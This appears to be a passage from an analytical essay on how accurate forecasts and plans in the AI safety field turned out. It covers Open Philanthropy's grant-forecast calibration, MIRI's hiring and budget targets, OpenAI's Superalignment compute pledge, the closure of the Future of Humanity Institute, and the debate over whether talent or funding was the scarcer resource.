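| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

A forecast on a boundary belongs to the lower group, so the 40–50% row includes forecasts of exactly 50%.

The mean Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50%. The median was 0.160, the score for giving 60% to an event that happened.

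Prieto calls the score "rather modest" and compares it with 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events, and an average of 0.150 for the combined forecasts on Metaculus. Both comparisons are unfair to the grantmakers because the questions were different and forecasters on both platforms could update their answers as news arrived, whereas investigators forecast each question only once.

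### Telling successes from failures

The table shows that events with higher stated probabilities generally happened more often. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the share of events that happened in each group and the base rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. In the 80–90% group, for example, 83% of the events happened, which is 31.5 percentage points above the base rate, and the squared difference is about 0.099. The average over all ten groups is 0.037. When half of the events happen, the highest possible resolution is 0.25.

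The Brier score can then be split into three parts, where *b* is the base rate:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the shares of events that happened. The last term is the score that someone would get by giving every event the base rate. In slides for a June 2022 workshop, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, gave the figures:

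0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

A calibration error of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Removing that error would have improved the score only to 0.213, while doubling the resolution would have improved it to 0.180. So the investigators' main weakness was in telling which events would happen. Their resolution was about the same as if they had sorted the events into two equal groups, with 69% happening in one and 31% in the other.

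Muehlhauser, who had led the forecasting work, thought people could become well calibrated through training and reflection on the limits of their knowledge, but that good resolution required researching each question. Investigators typically spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast. If this limited their resolution, they could improve it by spending more time, though Prieto wasn't sure this would be worth the effort.

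One reader suggested instead that investigators chose the questions they were most uncertain about. In the table, a third of the scored forecasts are between 40% and 60%, which gives this some support. Forecasts near 50% add little to resolution, however well the forecaster understands the grantee. The reader had noticed the same habit in their own forecasting, so they sometimes rolled a die to choose the number in a question, such as how many countries a grantee would have staff in.

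The forecasts also provide little evidence of how well Open Philanthropy chose between applicants. Staff didn't score forecasts for grants that didn't go ahead, so the scores cover only applicants who had already been selected. An investigator might be good at rejecting weak applicants, which the scores can't measure, but unable to tell which of the remaining ones would meet their hiring targets.

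### How overconfident the forecasters were

The clearest sign of overconfidence is in the forecasts above 90%. Staff made eight of these, and three of the predicted events did not happen. If each event had truly had a 95% chance, three or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time. But the forecasts may not have been independent, and the worst of ten groups will look bad partly by chance. With only eight forecasts, the true rate at which such events happen is also very uncertain. The method Prieto used gives a 90% credible interval from about 35% to 83%.

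Prieto concluded that staff were reasonably well calibrated apart from this group, and possibly the 70–80% group. A reader disagreed, pointing to weak signs of overconfidence in the other extreme groups, which together are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. For example, staff gave the events in the lowest group an average chance of 6%, but 11% of them happened, so staff were too confident that these events wouldn't happen.

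Prieto called this a very good point and tried three further tests. The first split the forecasts at 50%, and its results leaned towards overconfidence, but the margins of error were wide enough to include perfect calibration. The second used a Metaculus formula in which a score between 0 and 1 indicates overconfidence. The score was 0.175, with no margin of error, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

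For the third test, Prieto fitted a straight line to the ten groups, plotting the share of events that happened against the stated probability. A slope of 1 indicates perfect calibration, and a lower slope means the stated probabilities were too extreme. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1.00, which Prieto considered stronger evidence of overconfidence than the other two results.

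A fit to ten points gives the group of eight forecasts as much influence as the group of 151. Another reader suggested treating each forecast as a separate point. Doing this with the published table, with each forecast placed at the middle of its group's range, gives a slope of about 0.84, with an interval from 0.69 to just under 1.00. Leaving out the eight most confident forecasts raises the slope to 0.87 and moves the interval to 0.72 to 1.03, which includes 1. The staff were probably a little overconfident in general, but the evidence for this depends partly on those eight forecasts.

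The correction would be small, since with a slope of 0.84, a forecast of 80% should have been about 77%. According to Muehlhauser, statements that untrained people make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time, a much larger error than the investigators made in most groups of their forecasts. Calibration also varied a lot between investigators, so some of them may have had no reason to be less confident.

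Although the investigators were overconfident, their forecasts were at most about three percentage points too optimistic on average. Only 2% of the forecasts described a bad outcome, so expecting too much of grantees would have made the average probability too high. Of the events they forecast, 51% happened. The average forecast would have been about 54% even if every forecast outside the lowest group had been at the top of its range.

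### Self-scoring and missing scores

Investigators usually scored their own forecasts because they were the ones in contact with the grantee, so they could unintentionally resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. For example, one forecast gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years. If the expert's opinion was mixed, the investigator had to decide whether that counted as "very good". Favourable scoring would make the forecasts look better at separating successes from failures, so the true resolution may be even lower than 0.037. It could also hide some overconfidence.

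Investigators also chose the questions, so they could pick easy ones or avoid the parts of a project that mattered most. Prieto was "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. Every forecast counts equally towards the Brier score, so the score gives investigators no reason to take more care over important events than trivial ones.

A reader proposed having a colleague read each write-up and ask for forecasts on whatever seemed important. Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar, but Prieto thought it would be hard to do on a large scale because the colleague would need to know a lot about the grant, much of the information was confidential, and investigators had little time to explain it.

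Another reader suspected that investigators might exaggerate their confidence to help a grant win approval. Prieto didn't know how much the forecasts influenced decisions, but thought that decision-makers treated them as one piece of evidence among others. According to the slides, some staff saw little value in writing forecasts because the forecasts had so little connection to decisions. If so, investigators had little to gain by exaggerating. There is also little sign of exaggeration in the results, since investigators gave a probability above 90% in only eight of the 743 scored cases and their average forecast was close to the base rate. A few inflated forecasts could still explain the failures in the top group.

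Missing scores are a larger source of uncertainty. Of the 1,345 forecasts ready for scoring, 602 (45%) had not been scored as true or false. Staff had marked 115 of these "not assessed" because the wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, a condition hadn't been met or the grant hadn't gone ahead. The other 487 were overdue, mostly because they belonged to active grants and investigators would score them only when considering a renewal.

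The overdue forecasts probably aren't a random sample. Grants that might be renewed could be going better than average, in which case more of the hoped-for events would have happened. If the overdue forecasts turned out no better than answering 50% every time, the overall score would rise from 0.217 to 0.230. They would have to average 0.30 to raise it to 0.25, the score for guessing. The finding that the forecasts were somewhat better than guessing is therefore fairly secure, though the exact score could change.

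### Why longer forecasts did no worse

About half of the forecasts were for two years ahead or less, and 13% were for four years or more. The longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, although forecasting usually gets harder further into the future. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose the questions, accuracy was lower for longer-range forecasts.

Prieto suggested that investigators avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. On PredictionBook, a site where people choose their own questions, long-range forecasts scored better than short-range ones, perhaps because users pick only easy long-range questions. The difficulty of a forecast may also depend more on the number of steps before the outcome than on the number of years. For example, a delay that stretches a research project from two years to four may not make it harder to predict whether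 the project will produce a particular finding.

This result gives little reason to trust long-range predictions about the AI safety community. Grant investigators could avoid hard questions, such as how many staff a grantee would have in five years, but someone who wants to know how many AI safety researchers there will be in 2030 can't switch to an easier question.

### Forecasts on individual AI safety grants

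Some of Open Philanthropy's public grant pages include the investigators' forecasts. The clearest AI safety example is the 2016 page for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) awarded CHAI $5,555,550 over five years and gave a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation reasonably good.

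This forecast was more cautious than the centre's own plans. Its founder, Stuart Russell, estimated that with full funding it could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant provided only about $1.1 million a year, so reaching $2 million would probably require other donors. The forecast also had two parts, and if they were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 71% chance of coming true for both to have a 50% chance.

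Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 and now lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. The renewal suggests that the centre had kept a good reputation, but doesn't show how much the centre was spending in August 2018. The forecast's Brier score is 0.25 whether or not it came true.

A 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours had more informative forecasts, although it supported career advice in general rather than AI safety alone. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 "impact-adjusted plan changes" (career changes weighted by their estimated importance) that year, and a 33% chance that it would claim at least 2,400. 80,000 Hours would count the plan changes itself, so a generous count could make these forecasts come true. The investigator also gave a 60% chance that the organisation would hire at least two people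 in 2017.

Other AI safety grant pages used words instead of numbers.

| Grant | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2016 | "strong chance" of renewal the next year | renewed in 2017 |
| MIRI, 2016 | renewal unlikely in two to three years without a stronger case for its research | renewed in 2019, after the case had become stronger |
| Percy Liang's research at Stanford, 2017 | "optimistic" about renewal | renewed for three years |

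The first and third expectations were correct, but they don't have a definite Brier score. The MIRI forecast would score 0.01 if "strong chance" meant 90%, and 0.16 if it meant 60%. Both expectations were about whether Open Philanthropy would give more money, at a time when it was expanding its work on AI, so they are better evidence of how well the staff knew their own intentions than of how well they could judge a research group.

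The details of the MIRI grants make the forecast look weaker. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research and gave it $500,000 instead of about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers of its papers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. They found most of the work unimpressive, but by MIRI's account their reviews were weak evidence about its progress.

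A year later, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It said the increase came "sooner than expected", mainly because of a very positive review from an outstanding machine learning researcher. The staff had correctly predicted a renewal, but not that the annual amount would be two and a half times as large. The review also made the case for MIRI's research more robust, so the further $2,652,500 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) doesn't contradict the warning about renewals.

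Open Philanthropy's first grant to Liang was $1,337,600 over four years. It thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that Liang decided the work wasn't a good fit for the research group. Open Philanthropy later gave $1.5 million for another three years, about 50% more per year.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced the largest early grant, $30 million over three years for OpenAI, mainly to gain a role in its safety and governance work. It published no probabilities, but wrote that OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important if AI transformed the world within about 20 years. OpenAI has since become one of the leading AI companies, which fits the prediction. But the case for the grant depended on whether the partnership would make OpenAI safer, and Open Philanthropy didn't state how likely that was. It planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough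 one after three years, but a reader who later searched for a published review found none.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports about $40 million in grants for AI risk in 2017. About $35 million of this went to OpenAI, MIRI and Liang, and the public pages for those grants contain no numerical forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) has none either, but it lists questions to ask later, such as which new staff the institute had hired. Investigators may have made private forecasts for these grants, since Muehlhauser mentioned in 2016 that staff tracked some forecasts without publishing them.

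### What a newer review could test

In 2025, Open Philanthropy still referred readers to the June 2022 review for its forecasting record. It had meanwhile put more effort into forecasting, hiring someone in August 2023 to lead both its grants for forecasting and its internal forecasts. Prieto later joined the team full time. This extra effort doesn't show that the forecasts improved, and the 2022 slides had found no sign of greater accuracy over time.

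Much more evidence of forecast accuracy should now be available. In March 2022, 1,448 forecasts had not yet come due, nearly twice as many as investigators had scored. About three quarters of all forecasts were for less than three years ahead, so many of the 1,448 must have come due by 2025.

A score for each cause would be particularly useful for AI safety. In the 2022 review, a quarter of the causes had Brier scores of 0.25 or worse, no better than guessing. Prieto didn't name them, so the AI safety forecasts could have been among the least accurate or the most accurate.

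## What organisations said they would do, and what they did

Many of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were about whether a grantee would hire as many people as it planned. Organisations often publish such plans to attract donors and staff. The plans below come from fundraising posts, launch announcements and annual updates from 2015 to 2025, and each includes a number of staff, a budget or a deadline. They were chosen without regard to whether they succeeded.

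Most of the examples in this section come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regularly published targets and later reported how it had done. This makes MIRI unusually easy to check, but it isn't a typical organisation. Including only published plans would leave out the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, but closures matter to anyone predicting the field's size.

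When organisations missed their targets, it was usually because they hired slowly, because a parent institution withdrew its support, or because their leaders decided to do something else. These causes can produce the same outcome ratio, but each supports a different conclusion about the people who made the plan.

### MIRI's hiring plans

In July 2015 MIRI had three researchers and two more about to start. MIRI (2015) told donors what it would do at five levels of funding. With $250,000 it could add one to three researchers, for a team of six to eight, and with $500,000 it could expand to about ten.

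The fundraiser brought in $632,011, but the team had only six researchers at the end of the year, according to the annual review by MIRI (2016). In its next fundraising post, in September 2016, MIRI (2016) reported seven, with two more due to join in the coming months. MIRI had raised enough money for ten researchers, but a year later it had seven, the number it had planned to have if it raised half as much. The plan had no deadline, so it hadn't strictly failed, but MIRI expected to spend slightly less than its 2016 budget because it had hired fewer researchers than expected.

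The September 2016 post set an eventual goal of 13 to 17 technical researchers and a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, after which MIRI would probably stop growing. Fifteen months later, MIRI had dropped that limit and planned to add about ten people to its research team within two years, most of them software engineers (MIRI, 2017). It thought engineers would be easier to find than mathematicians who could work independently.

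Halfway through the period, MIRI had added only two. It still considered ten "doable (though ambitious)", and growth then sped up. In December, MIRI (2019) reported that it was up eight research staff, with a ninth due to start in February, which would bring the team to 20. It expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

| Plan | Starting size | Planned size | Later size | Ratio of total size | Ratio of growth |
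|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, no deadline | 5 | 10 | 7 (September 2016) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2017, two years | 11 | 21 | 19 (December 2019) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2019, two years | 20 | 30 | about 10 (September 2022) | 0.33 | below zero |

The 2022 figure is from Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which estimated that MIRI had 5 to 20 researchers, well below 30 even at the top of the range. The other figures are MIRI's own, though it counted "core researchers" in 2015 and research staff, including many engineers, in 2019. The 2017 result may also look slightly worse than it was. MIRI planned to hire ten people but reported a net increase of eight, so if anyone left, it may have made ten hires.

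A lack of money doesn't explain the shortfalls in 2015 and 2017. In 2017 MIRI told donors that $850,000 would pay for its full two-year plan and that $1.25 million would let it add people about twice as quickly if hiring went well. It raised $2.5 million, but the team still grew more slowly than planned.

MIRI already had trouble keeping researchers before the two-year plan began. Its team grew less in 2017 than it had budgeted for, which it attributed to higher staff turnover. It also wanted engineers who were both excellent programmers and committed to its mission, and it later described its research niches as "far more unusual and constrained" than those of Redwood Research. Donors could do little to increase the number of suitable people, even by funding higher salaries.

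MIRI said that its hires and trial workers typically came from its free workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, which lasted four and a half days. It ran eight of these workshops in 2019 and expected to run ten in 2020. In March 2020, it moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas because of the pandemic, and it didn't report the number of workshops in its end-of-year update. If most of the planned workshops didn't happen, MIRI lost its main way of finding staff just as it began its most ambitious hiring plan.

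### Budgets and fundraisers

MIRI's budget forecasts erred in both directions. The table compares them with its later figures, using the midpoint where it gave a range.

| Year | Forecast made | Forecast | Spending | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | before September 2016 | $1.83m | $1.73m | 0.95 |
| 2017 | April 2017 | $2.1m–$2.5m | about $1.9m | 0.83 |
| 2019 | late 2017 | $3.5m | about $6m | 1.71 |
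| 2019 | late 2018 | $4.4m–$5.5m | about $6m | 1.21 |
| 2020 | December 2019 | $6.8m | $7.7m | 1.13 |
| 2025 | December 2024 | $6.5m–$7m | about $7.1m | 1.05 |

Up to 2017, MIRI spent less than planned because it had fewer staff than planned. In 2019 it spent 71% more than it had forecast two years earlier, even though it had hired slightly fewer researchers than planned. The forecast already assumed that the research team would roughly double, so MIRI must have spent much more per researcher than expected, including support staff, offices and other expenses. Anyone who used MIRI's spending to estimate its research staff would have wrongly concluded that it had far exceeded its hiring plan.

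MIRI attributed most of the excess in 2020 to pandemic precautions, including moving staff. The 2025 forecast was the most accurate of those MIRI exceeded, although MIRI had called it highly uncertain because it didn't know how hiring would go.

Its fundraising results were harder to predict because a few large gifts could decide whether it met its targets. In 2016 it had raised $589,248 of its $750,000 basic target by the deadline, and donors made up the difference in the following weeks. The 2017 fundraiser brought in twice its highest target.

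The same thing happened on a larger scale in December 2025, when MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million, which would leave it with two years of reserves. It said it didn't know how many of its former donors would support its new work. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than two thirds of the individual donations arrived on or after Christmas Day.

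In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards, bringing the total to $16.3 million. The outcome ratio is 0.57 at the deadline and 2.7 with the later gifts included. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but it roughly tripled its reserves and said it could hire with much more confidence.

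### MIRI's change of aim

MIRI missed its 2019 hiring target because it stopped trying to meet it. Its 2017 and 2019 hiring plans were meant to expand a new, mostly unpublished research programme to find foundations for AI that would make it easier to align than modern machine learning does.

In December 2019 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that progress on a MIRI research programme had been slower than expected but steady, and predicted exciting results on central problems "reasonably soon". A year later MIRI (2020) published his conclusion that the programme had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the programme or moved to different experiments.

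Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He did say that slowness was part of the problem, because he thought advanced AI might arrive before the work could be useful. By that reasoning, missing the target was better than hiring ten more people for the same programme.

MIRI had been better at predicting its research over a single year. For 2015, it expected modest progress in four of its five main areas and limited progress in the fifth. It later judged that it had done better than expected in one area (reasoning about unproved mathematical claims), worse in another (AI systems that let people correct their mistakes), and about as expected in the other three. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because MIRI graded itself and "modest" is vague. Modest progress on work already under way is also much easier to predict correctly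 than the success of a new programme.

MIRI began to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023. Its 2024 strategy update made the change official, saying that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it had expected.

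Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, added a dissenting note to MIRI's announcement of its new strategy. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should hire more empirical researchers, whose findings could persuade regulators and AI companies. A reader who welcomed the new strategy wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge could do such different work.

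After the first year, a reader complained that MIRI's end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024) contained barely any details of what the organisation had done. An employee replied that much of the year had gone into hiring, setting up teams and preparing projects for later. By December 2025 MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, a separate governance team and a bestselling book. Its spending had fallen from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, then recovered to about $7.1 million. Most of the money now paid for different people doing different work, although the total was close to its 2020 level.

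### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over the four years.

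The company called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and warned that success wasn't guaranteed, but said it was optimistic. It gave no probability, but it defined success more carefully than most organisations do by requiring that a solution come with evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety communities.

The team lasted just over ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for extra computing power between quarterly budgets.

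According to one of them, OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the computing power coming in the last year. Under the last reading, a small allocation in the first year would be on schedule, though it would clearly breach the commitment under the first.

OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not of what it secured later. If its computing power doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. Readers who remembered the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power would have expected far more than it had promised.

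Leike wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, and the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

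OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. This suggests that the company's aim had partly changed, in addition to the loss of support.

That summer, members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. In reply, OpenAI promised to continue allocating 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. It also told the senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team.

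The original announcement only partly supports this answer. OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute to the problem. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI later counted those existing efforts towards the 20%, it could meet the new version of the pledge without doing any of the superintelligence research that the original pledge was meant to support.

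More people left over the summer, including another co-founder, John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within months. The four-year goal isn't due until July 2027, so it is too early to say it was missed, but the plan for a team to pursue it failed after a little over a fifth of that time.

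MIRI's staff gave up a major research plan after its researchers decided that their approach wasn't working. OpenAI's team also gave one up, but Leike still wanted to do the research and said that his team couldn't get what it needed.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005, did much of the earliest research on existential risk. It closed in April 2024. The institute belonged to Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The institute blamed growing administrative obstacles within the faculty. The university said the closure resulted from its regular reviews of how to organise research.

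Donors couldn't fix this, because the institute needed the faculty's permission to spend donations on new staff. An outsider forecasting from the institute's past growth would also have missed the problem. In September 2022, two years into the hiring freeze, McAleese estimated that the institute had ten technical safety researchers, the same number as MIRI.

Nobody seems to have published a probability that the institute would close. Open Philanthropy's public page for its 2017 grant to the institute contained no numerical forecast, and Open Philanthropy staff rarely made forecasts about bad outcomes. McAleese's growth curve didn't allow for closures either.

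The two headcounts allow a rough estimate of the risk of closure. McAleese named 21 technical organisations and research groups in 2022 and marked three of them as closed in 2025. These were the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's technical research, and a group at New York University whose leader, Sam Bowman, had moved to Anthropic. Three closures among 21 organisations in three years is about 5% a year. At that rate, an organisation would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

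Leaving out MIRI, which changed its work but didn't close, lowers the closure rate to about 3% a year and raises the chance of surviving ten years to 72%. The true risk could be quite different, because the sample is small and several of the organisations were less than a year old in 2022. One of the 21, Encultured AI, is missing from the later list without explanation. Even at the lower rate, a field of 50 organisations would lose one or two a year on average.

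### The UK taskforce that became an institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million in initial funding for a taskforce on large AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The government also said it would maintain the institute's yearly funding for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute still needed the money.

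The launch announcement gave a budget but no staffing target, so the institute's hiring can't be checked against one. Its funding has continued through a change of government at £66 million a year, a rate at which the initial £100 million would have lasted about 18 months. By its own count, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, which makes it several times as large as the team MIRI had hoped to build by 2021.

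It was the largest technical organisation on the 2025 list, ahead of Anthropic, even by McAleese's lower estimate. It didn't exist when McAleese made the first count, so a forecast built from the plans of every organisation active in 2022 would have left out the field's largest single source of new technical staff, as well as the closures of other organisations.

The institute had advantages that most nonprofits lack. It didn't have to raise money from donors every year, and leading AI companies had reasons to cooperate with a government. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether a charity with the same amount of money could have grown as fast.

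### Staff numbers in the two headcounts

Most organisations have never published a hiring target, but some appear in both of McAleese's lists. The table shows the larger of these, with McAleese's 95% range for 2022. All the figures are an outsider's estimates of technical safety staff.

| Organisation | 2022 estimate | 2022 range | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | 30 |
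| FAR.AI | 10 | 5–15 | 15 |
| Conjecture | 10 | 5–20 | 10 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 15 |
| Center for AI Safety | 10 | 5–14 | 5 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 5–50 | 10 |

Every estimate for 2025 lies within the range for 2022, so any one organisation's apparent change could be entirely due to error in the 2022 estimate. Anthropic's growth is plausible because the whole company grew enormously, but McAleese had low confidence in the figure of 15. Redwood Research's fall from 12 to 10 is too small to be meaningful.

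Some of the apparent declines depend on how people were categorised. The Center for AI Safety seems to have halved, but McAleese also counted five people there in advocacy in 2025, which brings the total back to ten. The two OpenAI counts show a decline, but they were taken three years apart, and in between its Superalignment team alone grew to at least 25 people and then collapsed.

McAleese listed MIRI's technical work as closed in 2024 and estimated that it had five people working on advocacy. MIRI said in December 2025 that it had about seven communications staff and a governance team, and that it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. The estimate was right about MIRI's change of direction but undercounted its staff.

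FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, has since set a target that should be easier to check. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it said it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. McAleese also estimated that FAR.AI had 15 researchers in 2025, only five more than three years earlier, so it would have to hire about nine times as fast to meet the target. It has the money, as MIRI did in 2015 and 2017, so the result will depend mainly on whether it can find and keep the researchers.

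## Predictions of whether money or people would run short, and where people would go

Some organisations, like FAR.AI, have money but need people, while others have had good candidates but no money to pay them. Since 2015, members of the AI safety community have repeatedly predicted which shortage would hold the field back. Until 2022, most thought people were scarcer than money. In 2023, many thought money was scarcer, and by 2025 a shortage of people was again the main worry. Many of the early predictions covered effective altruism as a whole, with AI safety as a leading example.

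### Two kinds of shortage

In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd called a cause talent-constrained if adding a paid worker with a particular skill would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that worker's salary. Suppose a research group pays each employee $150,000 a year. The group is short of people if an extra $150,000 donation would sit in the bank because nobody suitable has applied, and short of funding if the donation would let it hire someone already waiting for an offer.

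*Talent vs. funding constraints* describes two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, can barely cover its costs, and has had to pass over several good applicants.

A field can be short of both people and money at once because neither can always go where it is needed. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme at MATS, which made about 120 offers. That same spring, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. Most of the people MATS turned away were probably too inexperienced for those jobs. Similarly, Good Ventures is a private foundation and can't pay for political campaigns, so a campaign group may badly need donations while research groups have plenty.

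### Todd's prediction of a lasting shortage of people

In 2015, Todd thought that most causes effective altruists supported were already more short of people than of money. He predicted that this imbalance would grow over the next two to five years and probably persist. In AI safety, he noted, institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had won large grants but might not find enough talented researchers to fill the posts.

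Todd based the prediction on two expected sources of new money. He expected donations from people "earning to give", or taking high-paying jobs in order to donate, to rise about tenfold over the next couple of years. He also expected Open Philanthropy's giving to grow from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing that would increase the supply of skilled staff as quickly. He also argued that, in the longer run, donors can fill a known funding gap fairly easily, but building a trusted team takes years.

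Todd was right about Open Philanthropy, which gave an average of roughly $250 million a year from 2017 to 2019. The tenfold rise looks much too large. Nobody seems to have counted these donors' gifts separately, but in 2017 a group of 22 of them expected their giving to grow by 28% a year. At that rate, their giving would take more than nine years to grow tenfold.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed the same group, 38 leaders and researchers, mostly at a meeting in California that August. Organisations rated themselves 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint on a scale from 0 to 4. The leaders thought that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 28% more good, while doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more. Those averages give larger organisations more weight. The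 unweighted figures are 36% and 48%, so larger organisations expected to gain less from extra money but about the same from more applicants.

Respondents also estimated how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The median answer was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The mean for a senior hire was $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one extreme answer. 80,000 Hours suspected that many people had answered such difficult questions quickly and without serious analysis.

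These answers support Todd's prediction for its first two years, but the choice of respondents made that result more likely. 80,000 Hours looked for organisations with full-time staff, all of which had found enough money to pay someone. It would have missed any project that had failed for lack of funds.

The ratings rose to 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding a year later, in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The survey had only 37 respondents, so the changes may mean little, but they show that leaders' ratings of both shortages could rise together.

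### Doubts from 2017 to 2019

Some people doubted that money would stay plentiful. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) mentioned a possible funding cliff in 2018, but no cliff appears in the field's total spending. 80,000 Hours estimated that spending at about $40 million for 2019, roughly six times the 2017 article's figure for 2016.

Others objected to describing the whole movement as short of talent. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a forum post from May 2018, argued that shortages varied greatly by cause and that someone who cared most about global poverty, for example, could do a lot of good by earning money to donate. That November, 80,000 Hours published *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, in which it accepted part of the blame for the confusion and wrote that causes lacked specific skills rather than "talent". In April 2019 it added a note to its 2015 article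 and both surveys, warning that they could mislead readers who hadn't seen the correction.

The next survey supported both Todd and the correction. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) lists 33 respondents, including six from Open Philanthropy. According to a later forum post, organisations rated themselves 3 out of 5 for talent constraint and 1 out of 5 for funding constraint, so leaders still felt the lack of people more. But in a separate 2019 survey of about 1,200 effective altruists, software engineering was the most common field in which respondents had at least three years' experience. In 2018, only four leaders had said that their own organisation would need more software developers. The movement had many capable people without the skills its organisations were looking for.

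### From surplus to gap, 2021 to 2023

By 2021 the discussion had moved to how to spend the money. Todd, who had just estimated that donors had committed $46 billion, told a conference that yearly giving would have to rise from about $400 million to more than $1 billion. That would require either a much larger community or projects that could each use far more money. He thought the active grantmaker, who finds and develops projects to fund, was among the most important roles. He would often have chosen one more person suited to such a role over millions of dollars a year in donations.

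Todd regretted calling the situation a "funding overhang", meaning that more money had been committed than the available people and projects could use well. He said the phrase made raising money sound easy, when funders were still rejecting anything below a very high standard.

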